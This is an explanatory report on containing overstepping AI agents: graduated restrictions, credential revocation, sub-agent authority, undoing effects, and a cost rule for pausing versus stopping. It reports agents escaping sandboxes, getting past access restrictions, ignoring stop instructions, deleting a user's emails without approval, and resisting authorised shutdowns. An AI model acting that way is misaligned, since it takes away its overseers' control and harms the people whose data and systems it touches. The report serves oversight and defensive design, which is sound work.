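| Autonomy | Planning 2, setting goals 0, tools and delegation 3, decisions 2 | 7 |
| Adaptability | Strategy 0, learning 0, response to conditions 1, response to people 1 | 2 |
| Continuity | Memory 1, continuity between contacts 1, complexity of state 1, accumulated knowledge 0 | 3 |

The agent scores high on tools and delegation because it can create sub-agents. The agent's index is 12/36, or 0.33, which puts it in the second of four tiers (above 0.25 and up to 0.50). Another assessor's total might differ by a point or two, but the agent would need seven more points to reach the third tier.

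Wang and colleagues give equal weight to each dimension rather than each criterion because they think each dimension needs a different kind of oversight. Both schemes give the same score, the total divided by 36, because every dimension has four criteria with the same maximum. An agent with the maximum score for autonomy and zero for everything else would also get 0.33. Because it had no memory and learned nothing, it would share a tier with the support agent, even though it could create its own goals and act without approval.

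De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues object to this kind of averaging. They would keep a separate rating for each risk, so that low scores on other risks could not offset access to payments or the power to take irreversible actions.

The index also doesn't measure possible damage. If the shop raised the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the score would stay at 0.33. If it let the agent remember customers' preferences between sessions, the score might rise to 0.39, although the agent couldn't spend any more money. Capability scores are a reasonable guide to how closely to monitor an agent in advance, because an agent that plans and delegates is harder to predict. But MI9 also contains higher-tier agents more strictly after equivalent violations, even though an agent's capability score is a poor guide to how serious a particular incident is.

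MI9 does consider an incident's context as well, including financial exposure, regulation and the difficulty of recovery. It then selects the containment level *c* that maximises

*P*(*c* | risk tier, context, policy).

Each organisation has to estimate these probabilities, and the paper doesn't define what makes a level "probable". Its worked examples are also rough. In one, a customer support agent starts rewriting refund policies and its index rises to 0.71, but whole-number scores can give only 0.69 or 0.72.

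The shop would do better to compare expected losses directly. The agent can pay out at most another $190 today, and approving its next few refunds would take the supervisor several minutes. A mild restriction is therefore a sensible start.

### MI9's four levels

MI9 has four levels of containment short of ending the agent's run.

| Level | What the agent can still do | What work is preserved | How MI9 enforces it |
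|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything, but high-risk decisions wait for a person | All current work | Records more events and adds approval points |
| No new plans | Finish the current task | The current task | Intercepts attempts to start a plan or change a goal |
| Fewer tools | Use the remaining tools, or safer versions of the others | Work that doesn't need the missing tools | Revokes permissions through the authorization component |
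| Isolation | Keep running without outside effects | The agent's internal state, for study | Moves the agent to an environment with simulated tool responses |

At the first level, the supervisor must approve each refund while the agent continues to read tickets and answer customers. This fails if she approves refunds without checking them. It also fails if the control plane collects more records but doesn't hold the refunds, because the agent can spend the remaining $190 before anyone reads the records.

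Blocking new plans is most useful in long jobs. An agent halfway through moving a database can finish the move instead of leaving the records split between two systems. But this level would also let the support agent complete its current task, which may be an eighth suspicious refund. It also requires a harness that exposes the agent's plans, and few harnesses do.

Removing tools suits the support agent better. The shop can withdraw the refund function and give the agent one that only drafts refunds for the supervisor. The agent can still answer questions about delivery times. The restriction fails if another tool has the same effect, such as one that issues vouchers. It can also cause trouble if the withdrawn function is needed to correct mistakes, for example because it both pays and cancels refunds.

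In isolation, the agent can propose a refund and receive a realistic confirmation, but no money moves. The shop can watch whether the agent keeps approving similar complaints. Every tool has to be simulated at the same time, because if the mail tool stayed live, the agent would tell real customers to expect money that nobody had sent. During isolation, a person has to answer the tickets. The agent's memory also fills with refunds that never happened, so the shop should delete that part of its memory before putting it back to work.

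The levels become steadily stricter only if the restrictions accumulate. Let *A*ₖ be the set of actions that the agent can take without approval at level *k*. Each step should satisfy

*A*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₖ.

If "no new plans" replaced the supervisor's approvals instead of adding to them, the agent could again pay the refund on its current ticket without approval. The level meant to be stricter would then put more money at risk than the level before it.

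### The finance paper's sequence

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring the agent more closely, then reducing its authority, sandboxing it and finally shutting it down in a controlled way. The steps resemble MI9's but don't include a separate one for planning. Their five levels of authority range from a person reviewing every output before it takes effect to a person reviewing exceptions afterwards. The support agent is roughly in the middle, since it acts alone within tight limits and under monitoring. One level down, it would propose each refund for a person to approve.

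Each agent also has a more detailed authority profile that covers matters such as financial importance, reversibility and exposure to outsiders. This allows finer restrictions than removing a tool. The shop could lower the limit from $50 to $10, for example, or allow refunds only when the courier's records confirm that a parcel is missing.

The sequence from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues ends with controlled shutdown, whereas in MI9, emergency termination is separate from the four levels.

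### Applying the levels to the refunds

At 11:00 the control plane makes every refund wait for the supervisor's approval, and she looks up the seven parcels. If the courier confirms that it lost a van, that explains the unusual morning, and the refunds were correct. She can then end the restriction and perhaps tell the agent about the van.

Suppose instead that the courier delivered five of the seven parcels. The shop withdraws the agent's refund permission but lets it keep answering questions and drafting refunds. If the shop then finds the same hidden instruction in all five complaints, it can no longer trust the agent's replies either, because the instruction may have affected those too. In that case, the shop isolates the agent and Dana takes over the tickets.

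The main argument for graduated containment is that at each step the shop loses only the part of the agent's work that it has reason to doubt. This depends on the restrictions applying to everything the agent has started.

### Sub-agents that outlast a restriction

Suppose the support agent created a sub-agent at 10:50 to handle a refund. If the sub-agent has its own credential, restricting the support agent may not affect it. When MI9 withdraws tools from a parent agent, it therefore also withdraws them from sub-agents where necessary. It may also monitor a parent more closely when one of its sub-agents breaks a rule.

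If the decision point calculates the intersection of permissions across the whole delegation chain for every request, the sub-agent loses the permission automatically. But this has no effect on a service that accepts the sub-agent's credential without consulting the decision point.

Another method makes a sub-agent's credential expire unless its parent keeps renewing it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a scheme, which limits how long sub-agents can outlive a parent that has stopped. A parent that is restricted but still running could keep renewing the credential, so the control plane would have to block the renewals.

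Withdrawing all authority below an agent can also stop legitimate work. The shop's accounting agent, for example, also works for the finance director. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link between agents while keeping any agent that has another valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that an agent kept this way must switch explicitly to that other source. Otherwise the accounting agent could finish the support agent's refund on the finance director's authority.

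### Credentials and work already under way

If the gateway looks up the agent's grant before every refund, the shop can block the next refund by withdrawing the grant. Some services instead accept a token until it expires. An agent that performs *v* operations per minute with a token valid for another *T* minutes can perform up to *v* × *T* operations after the shop withdraws its authority. At two refunds a minute, a token with five minutes left allows up to ten more refunds. A token limited to three refunds allows at most three, however fast the agent works.

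In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) used a simulation to compare four ways of ending an agent's authority. The agent performed 100 operations per time step.

| How the authority ends | Operations after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Delayed check when the agent uses the credential | 2,400 |
| Immediate cancellation, which takes five steps to arrive | 500 |
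| Credential expires after 50 operations | 50 |

The results follow almost directly from the settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic more than they test a real system. Limiting the number of uses requires more frequent renewals, but for payments the extra delay is probably worth it.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes checking for a suspension twice, before approval and again before execution. The component that carries out actions refuses high-consequence ones if it can't get current information about withdrawn permissions. In a small test, *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared PORTICO, which removes permissions when a subtask ends, with a system that left them in place. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to use those permissions, while the other system allowed them all. Both completed the tasks equally well, which suggests that withdrawing permissions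 promptly need not make an agent less useful.

A request made before a credential stops working may still be waiting in a queue afterward. According to Zhu and Wang, an acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted or attempted it. Ending a process doesn't cancel work it has already handed to another system, and revoking one token may leave credentials derived from it active. They propose adding a barrier to every service to refuse late actions under the old authority. In three of their test runs without the barrier, a scheduled action took effect after the attempt to stop it. In four runs with the barrier, the service rejected the action.

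If a service can't show whether old work remains, Zhu and Wang record the result as "indeterminate" and never count a timeout as success. The supervisor should do the same if the card processor doesn't reply, because a refund may still be in progress after she presses a button and the agent's window closes.

The agent framework's own controls may also fail. Khan (2026) tested six frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. In all five that offered approval before an action, some actions could take effect while the run was waiting for a person's approval. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. It did not happen in more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

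Khan tested a separate gate that held every effect until a decision arrived. It prevented all the failures he measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The shop should therefore hold refunds at its gateway rather than rely only on the framework's pause button.

### When the agent looks for another way

An agent that loses a tool may treat the loss as another obstacle to its task. If the support agent can't pay a refund, it may offer a voucher or ask the accounting agent to pay. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of seven models, agents' stated reasons for not complying with an authorised stop included putting the task first. That fits how agents behaved under ordinary pressure in AuthorizationBench.

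A clear refusal can keep an agent from retrying a blocked action. If the message is only "Refund failed", the agent may try again. A message such as "Refunds are suspended for review; put this ticket in the supervisor's queue and continue with the next" gives it an acceptable way to proceed. Wang and colleagues likewise want restricted agents to receive feedback they can interpret, so that the agents don't get stuck in loops.

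The restriction still has to hold if the agent ignores the message. The control plane should also record what the agent tries next. Repeating the same request once may be an ordinary retry, but if the agent tries vouchers, then account credits, then another agent, that is a reason to move to a stricter level.

### What the shop can undo

Restricting the agent at 11:00 does not reverse the $310 in refunds it has already paid. Someone has to take another action to repair the result.

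*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if an inverse action can put everything back exactly as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but another action can produce an acceptable result. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost would be prohibitive.

| Effect | Example | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent gives a ticket the wrong internal label | Restore the old label |
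| Compensable | The agent refunds $45 for a parcel that arrived | Ask for the money back and accept the lost time |
| Irreversible | The agent sends a customer another buyer's address | Warn the buyer, but the customer has already seen it |

The same action may belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If the wrong label triggered an email to the customer, restoring the label would not recall the email.

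Restoring an old state can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and another writer change it afterwards. Replacing the file with the saved copy removed both edits. Merging the versions kept both sets of legitimate text when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. Likewise, if Dana has added a note to a ticket since the agent changed it, the shop should correct only the agent's change.

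Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and put 115 in the least reversible class, or 57% of the 203 tools they placed outside the safest class. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they may understate how hard the tools' actions are to reverse. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels, agreed with only 75, and rated another 67 tools as harder to reverse than the drafts had.

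Compensation needs preparation because it is itself an action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation has its own permissions and dependencies and may fail. If the shop has removed the agent's access to payments, a person or a separate program must have permission to cancel refunds.

Letting the model work out the repair afterwards is also risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that mistakes become more likely as failed attempts and retries accumulate in the model's context. Instead, when the shop pays a refund, it should record how to cancel it and the deadline for doing so. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also proposes linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a complaint proves false, the shop can find every payment that relied on it. Such preparation seems rare,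 since only 27 of the 435 works in that survey included any rollback mechanism.

Compensating too early can be a second mistake. If the shop demands its money back from all seven customers and then learns that the courier lost their parcels, it has wronged them twice. The supervisor should normally finish the investigation first. But if the processor allows only same-day cancellation, she has to decide by the evening whether the evidence is good enough.

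### Restoring authority

A restriction needs an owner and a review date. Without them, the agent may remain restricted for months, or someone may restore everything at once because the queue is getting long. MI9 blocks new plans until a manual review but doesn't specify what the review has to establish.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give fuller conditions for raising an agent's authority. A person must approve and document the change, supported by evidence from stress tests or attempts to make the agent fail. They also require time limits, a way to reverse the decision, later recertification and, where the stakes are material, independent validation. An agent can lose authority immediately after a violation but never gains it automatically through good behaviour. This suits the shop, because an unnecessary restriction delays some refunds, while restoring a faulty agent's authority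 may let it keep paying false claims.

Before restoring the refund permission, the supervisor might require the courier's record for every missing-parcel refund. She could then replay the seven tickets with simulated tools and check that the agent refuses the false claims and still pays the two genuine ones. If it does, the shop could allow refunds up to $20 for a week before restoring the $50 limit.

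It should issue a new grant instead of reviving the old one, so that old credentials and queued requests stay invalid.

A short run without trouble is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault still affected one ticket in 50, the agent would handle 20 tickets without an error about two times in three. Replaying the tickets that caused the problem tests the repair more directly.

### What the evaluations measured

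Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. One Gemini model wrote the scenarios, another generated the governance logs, and a separate instance of the first model judged the results. The comparison systems combined existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, with Open Policy Agent.

| System | Violations detected | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 57.8% |
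| OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith and Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 2.0% |

MI9 did best on both measures. It detected nearly all the violations, but about four in ten attempts still went ahead. That may be acceptable for a reversible edit, but if a violation is detected only after a payment or message has been sent, the shop has to repair the damage.

Models wrote both the scenarios and the logs, so the results are weak evidence of what MI9 would do to a running agent. The comparison systems also lacked some of the planning information that MI9 received, so the test partly measured the value of that information. Most violations came from attacks such as prompt injection, and only nine scenarios involved privilege escalation.

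The evaluation doesn't show how often MI9 would restrict an agent needlessly. It included 362 benign scenarios, but its "false positive rate" is the share of detections that were false alarms. A deployer needs to know the share of harmless runs in which the system would intervene.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components that assessed two equally creditworthy groups, one of which had less credit history. With only local checks, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew to 0.41. When a central monitor reduced the authority of the worst components and corrected their behaviour, the gap stayed at 0.052, close to the chosen limit of 0.05. The components were formulas, not language models, and the monitor had direct access to the size of the gap. The simulation left out the business cost of containment, which the researchers propose to measure in field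 trials.

Neither evaluation included a group of agents that were shut down at the first sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues argue that abrupt termination can leave a trading agent's positions unprotected or corrupt its state, but they didn't measure how often this happens or how much it costs. No research preprint seems to have compared the losses from partially restricting overstepping agents with the losses from shutting the same agents down immediately.

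## Choosing between partial restriction and a full stop

A full stop ends all of an agent's activity at once and withdraws its credentials. Partial restriction keeps the agent running with less authority, for example by requiring more approvals or removing some tools. Without a direct comparison of the losses under each option, a deployer has to weigh the arguments and estimate those losses.

### Why keep the agent running

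Suppose a bank's trading agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures contracts that would offset a fall in the share price. If the bank stops the agent between the two trades, it owns the shares without that protection, and a 2% fall costs it $200,000. If the bank only blocks new plans, the agent can still sell the futures.

Wang and colleagues designed MI9's containment levels with such cases in mind. They add that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a trading desk, and that an abrupt shutdown may trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. For example, a program that keeps services running might restart the agent seconds later with the fault still present.

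If oversteps are rare, even a good detector may raise more false alarms than true ones, so a company that stops an agent at every alarm would mostly stop agents that did nothing wrong.

Operators also hesitate to stop an agent completely, because if they are wrong they have to explain the lost work to everyone who was waiting for it. It is tempting to watch for another ten minutes, while the agent keeps its full authority. A mild restriction is easier to justify on weak evidence, so an operator may apply it sooner. This account is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the delay for AI agents.

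Many products can only be fully on or fully off. In their review of 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues describe how Figma's design tool repeatedly reproduced Apple's Weather app from generic prompts. Figma disabled the feature for all users because it had no narrower control. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and shutdown.

### Why stop everything

An operator can stop an agent completely without first knowing why it misbehaved. After the seven suspicious refunds, the shop at first restricted only refunds, so the agent could keep sending suspect replies until someone found the hidden instruction in the complaints. A full stop at 11:00 would have avoided that risk.

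A full stop is also easier to test than a partial restriction, because the only correct result is that the agent takes no further action anywhere. An agent with six tools has 64 possible combinations of enabled and disabled tools, and few deployers will test them all, even though a tool left enabled might have the same effect as a disabled one.

Errors can also accumulate while people investigate. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-technology company Starkey Hearing, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues reviewed, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake, even while staff tried to stop it. Nobody could recover the cost of the visits already under way.

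The tools that a restricted agent keeps are a larger concern with newer models, because these models may keep trying until they get past a restriction that would have stopped earlier ones. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use, under monitoring, a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models that met a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying, in one case for an hour before it succeeded.

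### A rule for choosing

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, meaning that the agent is overstepping. A full stop causes a loss *S*, which includes lost work and the time to restart. Partial restriction causes a loss *C*, and if the alarm is true, the agent causes a further loss *R* with the authority it still has. For now, assume that a full stop prevents all further loss.

The expected cost of a full stop is then *S*, and the expected cost of partial restriction is *C* + *pR*. Partial restriction is cheaper when *C* + *pR* < *S*, or

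*p* < (*S* − *C*) / *R*.

Suppose a retailer has an agent that orders stock. Stopping it costs $2,000 in late deliveries and staff time, and restricting it costs $200, mostly for a supervisor to approve orders. If the alarm is true, the restricted agent causes another $6,000 of losses. The threshold is

(2,000 − 200) / 6,000 = 0.30,

so the retailer should restrict the agent if the chance of a true alarm is below 30% and stop it if the chance is higher.

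The chance that an alarm is true depends on both the detector and how common oversteps are. Suppose the detector raises an alarm in 95% of sessions with an overstep and in 1% of sessions without one. If one session in 1,000 contains an overstep, then 100,000 sessions include 100 with an overstep, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 8.7%, so the retailer should restrict the agent rather than stop it completely.

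If one session in 20 contains an overstep, the same detector produces 4,750 true alarms and 950 false ones. About 83% of alarms are true, so the retailer should stop the agent. With these costs, a full stop becomes the better choice once more than about one session in 220 contains an overstep.

| Sessions with an overstep | Chance that an alarm is true | Full stop | Partial restriction, *R* = $6,000 | Partial restriction, *R* = $1,000,000 |
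|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | $2,000 | $721 | About $87,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | $2,000 | $5,200 | About $833,500 |

The last column is for an agent that could do much more damage while restricted, perhaps because it can reach a customer database. The threshold falls to 1,800/1,000,000, or 0.18%. The retailer should then stop the agent at every alarm, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false when oversteps are rare. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a good reason for partial restriction only when the possible loss is moderate.

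MI9 uses emergency termination only for critical violations, and only when graduated containment has failed to reduce the risk. Trying milder measures first suits an agent whose mistakes cost $6,000. When a mistake could cost $1,000,000, the company may lose the full amount while it finds out whether those measures work.

A better detector can make full stops more attractive. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, and one session in 1,000 still contained an overstep, about 49% of alarms would be true. That would be above the 30% threshold, so the retailer should then stop agents that it previously only restricted.

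A second alarm can have the same effect. If another detector with the same error rates also flagged the session, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, the chance of an overstep would rise from 8.7% to about 90%. The true figure would be lower if both detectors read the same logs, because they would often make the same mistakes. Even so, the increase is a good reason to restrict an agent at the first alarm and stop it at the second.

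### What the rule assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that a full stop prevents all further loss. Requests may still be waiting in another system's queue, or a sub-agent may have its own credential. If a true alarm leads to a loss *Q* even after a full stop, the expected cost of stopping is *S* + *pQ*, and partial restriction is cheaper when

*p* < (*S* − *C*) / (*R* − *Q*),

as long as *R* is larger than *Q*. If the stock agent causes half of the $6,000 loss despite the stop, the threshold rises from 30% to 60%. A stop that leaves so much loss behind is worth using less often, although the better response is to repair it.

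Sometimes neither a partial restriction nor a full stop can prevent the harm. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and was probably over before anyone could have read an alarm, so only a check before the action could have prevented it.

The rule also uses a single figure, *S*, for the cost of stopping. Stopping the trading agent might cost $500 on most days and $200,000 on a day when the bank interrupts a hedge and the market falls. *S* should be the average across all days, including the rare expensive ones. If a possible loss could bankrupt a small firm, the firm should stop the agent at a lower probability than the formula gives, because an average is a poor guide to a loss that serious.

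Many deployers will have trouble estimating *p*, since the benchmark rates don't apply to ordinary use. A company can instead review a random sample of its own sessions, along with every session that caused an alarm. If the estimate is still uncertain, the company can work out the rate at which its choice would change. For the retailer, that rate is one in 220, so it doesn't need to know whether *p* is one in 2,000 or one in 5,000, since both are well below the threshold.

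*R* also depends on which authority the company removes. At 11:00, the support agent could pay at most another $190 in refunds that day. If a full stop would cost the shop $250 more than a restriction, the threshold is 250/190. That is more than 1, so if only refunds are at risk, restriction is cheaper even if the alarm is certainly true. Once the shop finds hidden instructions in the complaints, it also has to consider that the agent might send one customer another's address, so $190 is no longer a sensible estimate of *R*.

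An organisation should make these estimates for each kind of alarm before an incident happens. It can then write the response into the control plane, so that it takes effect without debate.

### The inbox that its owner could not protect from her phone

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the safety researcher whose agent deleted her messages without confirmation. On 23 February 2026, she connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to wait for her approval before acting. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's input.

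Yue later wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Futurism reports that it also ignored her instructions to stop. She ran to the computer it was running on and ended the process. By the time she got there, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Under the rule, a full stop was clearly the right choice here. Yue could see the deletions, so the alarm was certainly true, and she would have lost almost nothing by stopping an agent that was tidying a mailbox. A partial restriction that removed only the delete permission would also have saved the emails, but she had no working way to do either from where she was.

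Her messages, like limits written into a prompt, were only more text in the model's input. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 42 incidents, in which an attempt to stop a system, override it or hand its work to a person failed to restore human control. In 17 of them, the system was working with high autonomy. People who did regain control generally used something outside the conversation, such as a second device or an administrator's account. In one 2017 case, a German man's smart speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was away. He couldn't turn it off from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

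### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI used both responses with the model that kept trying. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model also got past the restrictions meant to prevent outside access and submitted the results to a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work, so stopping the model after that could not make the results private again.

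After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. The pause probably caused little disruption, since access was already limited and no customers depended on it. The company built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory, because a sequence of steps could be unacceptable even when each step looked acceptable.

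The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can inspect it and let the work continue if the alarm was false. This makes stopping much cheaper. If a pause costs the retailer $500 instead of $2,000, the threshold for the stock agent falls from 30% to (500 − 200)/6,000, or 5%, so even an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being true justifies a pause. The saving is smaller for a trading agent, because prices keep moving while it waits. Pausing also relies on the user, who wants the task finished and may resume the session without looking closely.

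Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, and another company might rate it as more severe. The replays were an imperfect test because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

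OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The model's return to use is encouraging, but OpenAI had also changed the model, the monitor and the users' controls, so the result doesn't show how much the pause itself contributed.

### A wider stop in July

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

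OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company next paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, many workloads were still on hold until security was strengthened, and safety research was due to move to the new environments first.

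OpenAI thus stopped first, then used graduated restrictions as it resumed. This order makes sense when the possible loss is large and nobody yet knows which systems are affected. The company says this approach came at great cost and delayed its research, but gives no figure.

The August post also sets a rule for later alarms. A highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This amounts to a very low threshold for *p*, which suits an activity that could cause very large losses. It also means the people on duty don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

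Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within half an hour of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring, so nearly an hour could pass between the first sign and the pause. That might be soon enough to interrupt a slow search for weaknesses, but not to stop a deletion.

### The September pause

A difficult case tested OpenAI's stop procedure on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it reached an outside chatbot and sent it questions about its task, which was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. The direct harm seems to have been small, and the agent didn't complete the task.

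Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the stop took about five times as long as it should have.

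OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools, including internal use. The incident involved only one agent's questions to a chatbot, but it disproved an assumption in the company's safety case for its training runs, that the model could not reach the live internet. Any other run that relied on the same network controls might have had the same weakness. A stop should cover everything that depends on the failed control, even if only one agent has exploited the failure so far.

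The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and had teams of agents look for more weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents escaped sandboxes and found new routes to the internet. The company fixed the problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, but it did not resume the run that had caused the incident.

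Finding those weaknesses is a good reason to think the pause was worthwhile, since restricting only the one agent would have left them in place. The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

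These cases also concern research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training and run in different settings from the released models that customers use. An 11-day pause delays a research programme, but it could put a small shop out of business if the shop had no other way to answer its customers.

### Anthropic's selective pauses

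TechTarget reports that in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that one incident went undetected for months. Its response was narrower than OpenAI's in September. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

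A selective pause is less disruptive than a general one because other work can continue. But it requires the company to know which activities carry the risk, and if the company is wrong, a dangerous activity continues. Anthropic's incidents had occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, which gave it a reason to start with those. OpenAI had less reason to pause selectively in September because the fault was in controls that many activities shared.

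### A halt in a safe state

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate. High-risk systems include many of those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so the shop's support agent would probably fall outside the requirement.

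The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

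Requiring a stop to end in a "safe state" settles much of the argument about the trading agent. Ending its process halfway through a hedge halts the agent but leaves the bank exposed. A better procedure would block new orders from the agent, cancel its unfilled ones, and hand the open position to a trader or to a simple program with authority only to reduce risk. Because the agent would take no part in these steps, a fault in it could not spoil the hedge.

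Someone has to build and test that program before the bank needs it, and it may fail in a market its designers did not expect. A safe state is much simpler for the support agent. The gateway blocks every action, open tickets go to Dana, and the supervisor looks up any payment whose outcome is unclear.

### Why each response needs the other

Partial restriction is safer when a full stop is available and works quickly. Suppose that, if the alarm is true, the stock agent still costs the retailer $2,000 an hour while restricted. If the retailer needs three hours to confirm the alarm and stop the agent, *R* is $6,000 and the threshold is 30%. If it can do both in 15 minutes, *R* is $500, which is less than the $1,800 that partial restriction saves, so the retailer can restrict first whatever the probability. A quick stop limits only losses that build up over time, so it doesn't help with an agent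 that can do all its damage in one action.

A company that can partially restrict its agents will use the full stop less often, and its staff will have less reason to disable or ignore it.

Every sequence of restrictions therefore needs a final step that works without the agent's cooperation. The control plane has to block the agent's actions at every enforcement point first, so that it also catches queued requests, and then withdraw the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. It can then end the process and prevent an automatic restart. A message asking the model to stop is not enough, as Yue found. A pause button in the harness is also not enough if the harness has frozen or a program that the agent started earlier is still running.

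The person on duty must be able to start all this from anywhere, including from a phone, and must know beforehand that they have the authority to do it. Saving the agent's state reduces the work lost in a stop, but the stop should not wait for the agent to save it.

With an automatic stop, no one has to decide in time, but staff may come to rely on it. In September, OpenAI's reviewer had the alert within minutes, but the run continued for hours because the automatic stop that people expected did not happen. A company can find out whether its stop works only by using it, preferably in a drill.

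## Checking that the limits hold

Before real customers depend on the support agent, the shop's owner has to accept or reject the deployment. She has a written grant, a gateway, a supervisor and a stop procedure, and she needs test results to judge whether they work as designed.

### Five measures

| Measure | How the shop calculates it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Refunds and messages with a matching ruling, as a share of all that took effect | 100% |
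| Out-of-scope actions allowed | Forbidden test actions that took effect, as a share of those proposed | 0% |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Permitted test actions that the control plane refused or held, as a share of those proposed | At most 2% |
| Time to restriction | Seconds from the signal until the agent can no longer act on its old authority | At most 30 |
| Effects in that time | Actions that took effect between the signal and the restriction | At most 6 |

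The targets here are invented. The owner should write down her own before she sees any results, because it's easy to find reasons why a disappointing figure is good enough.

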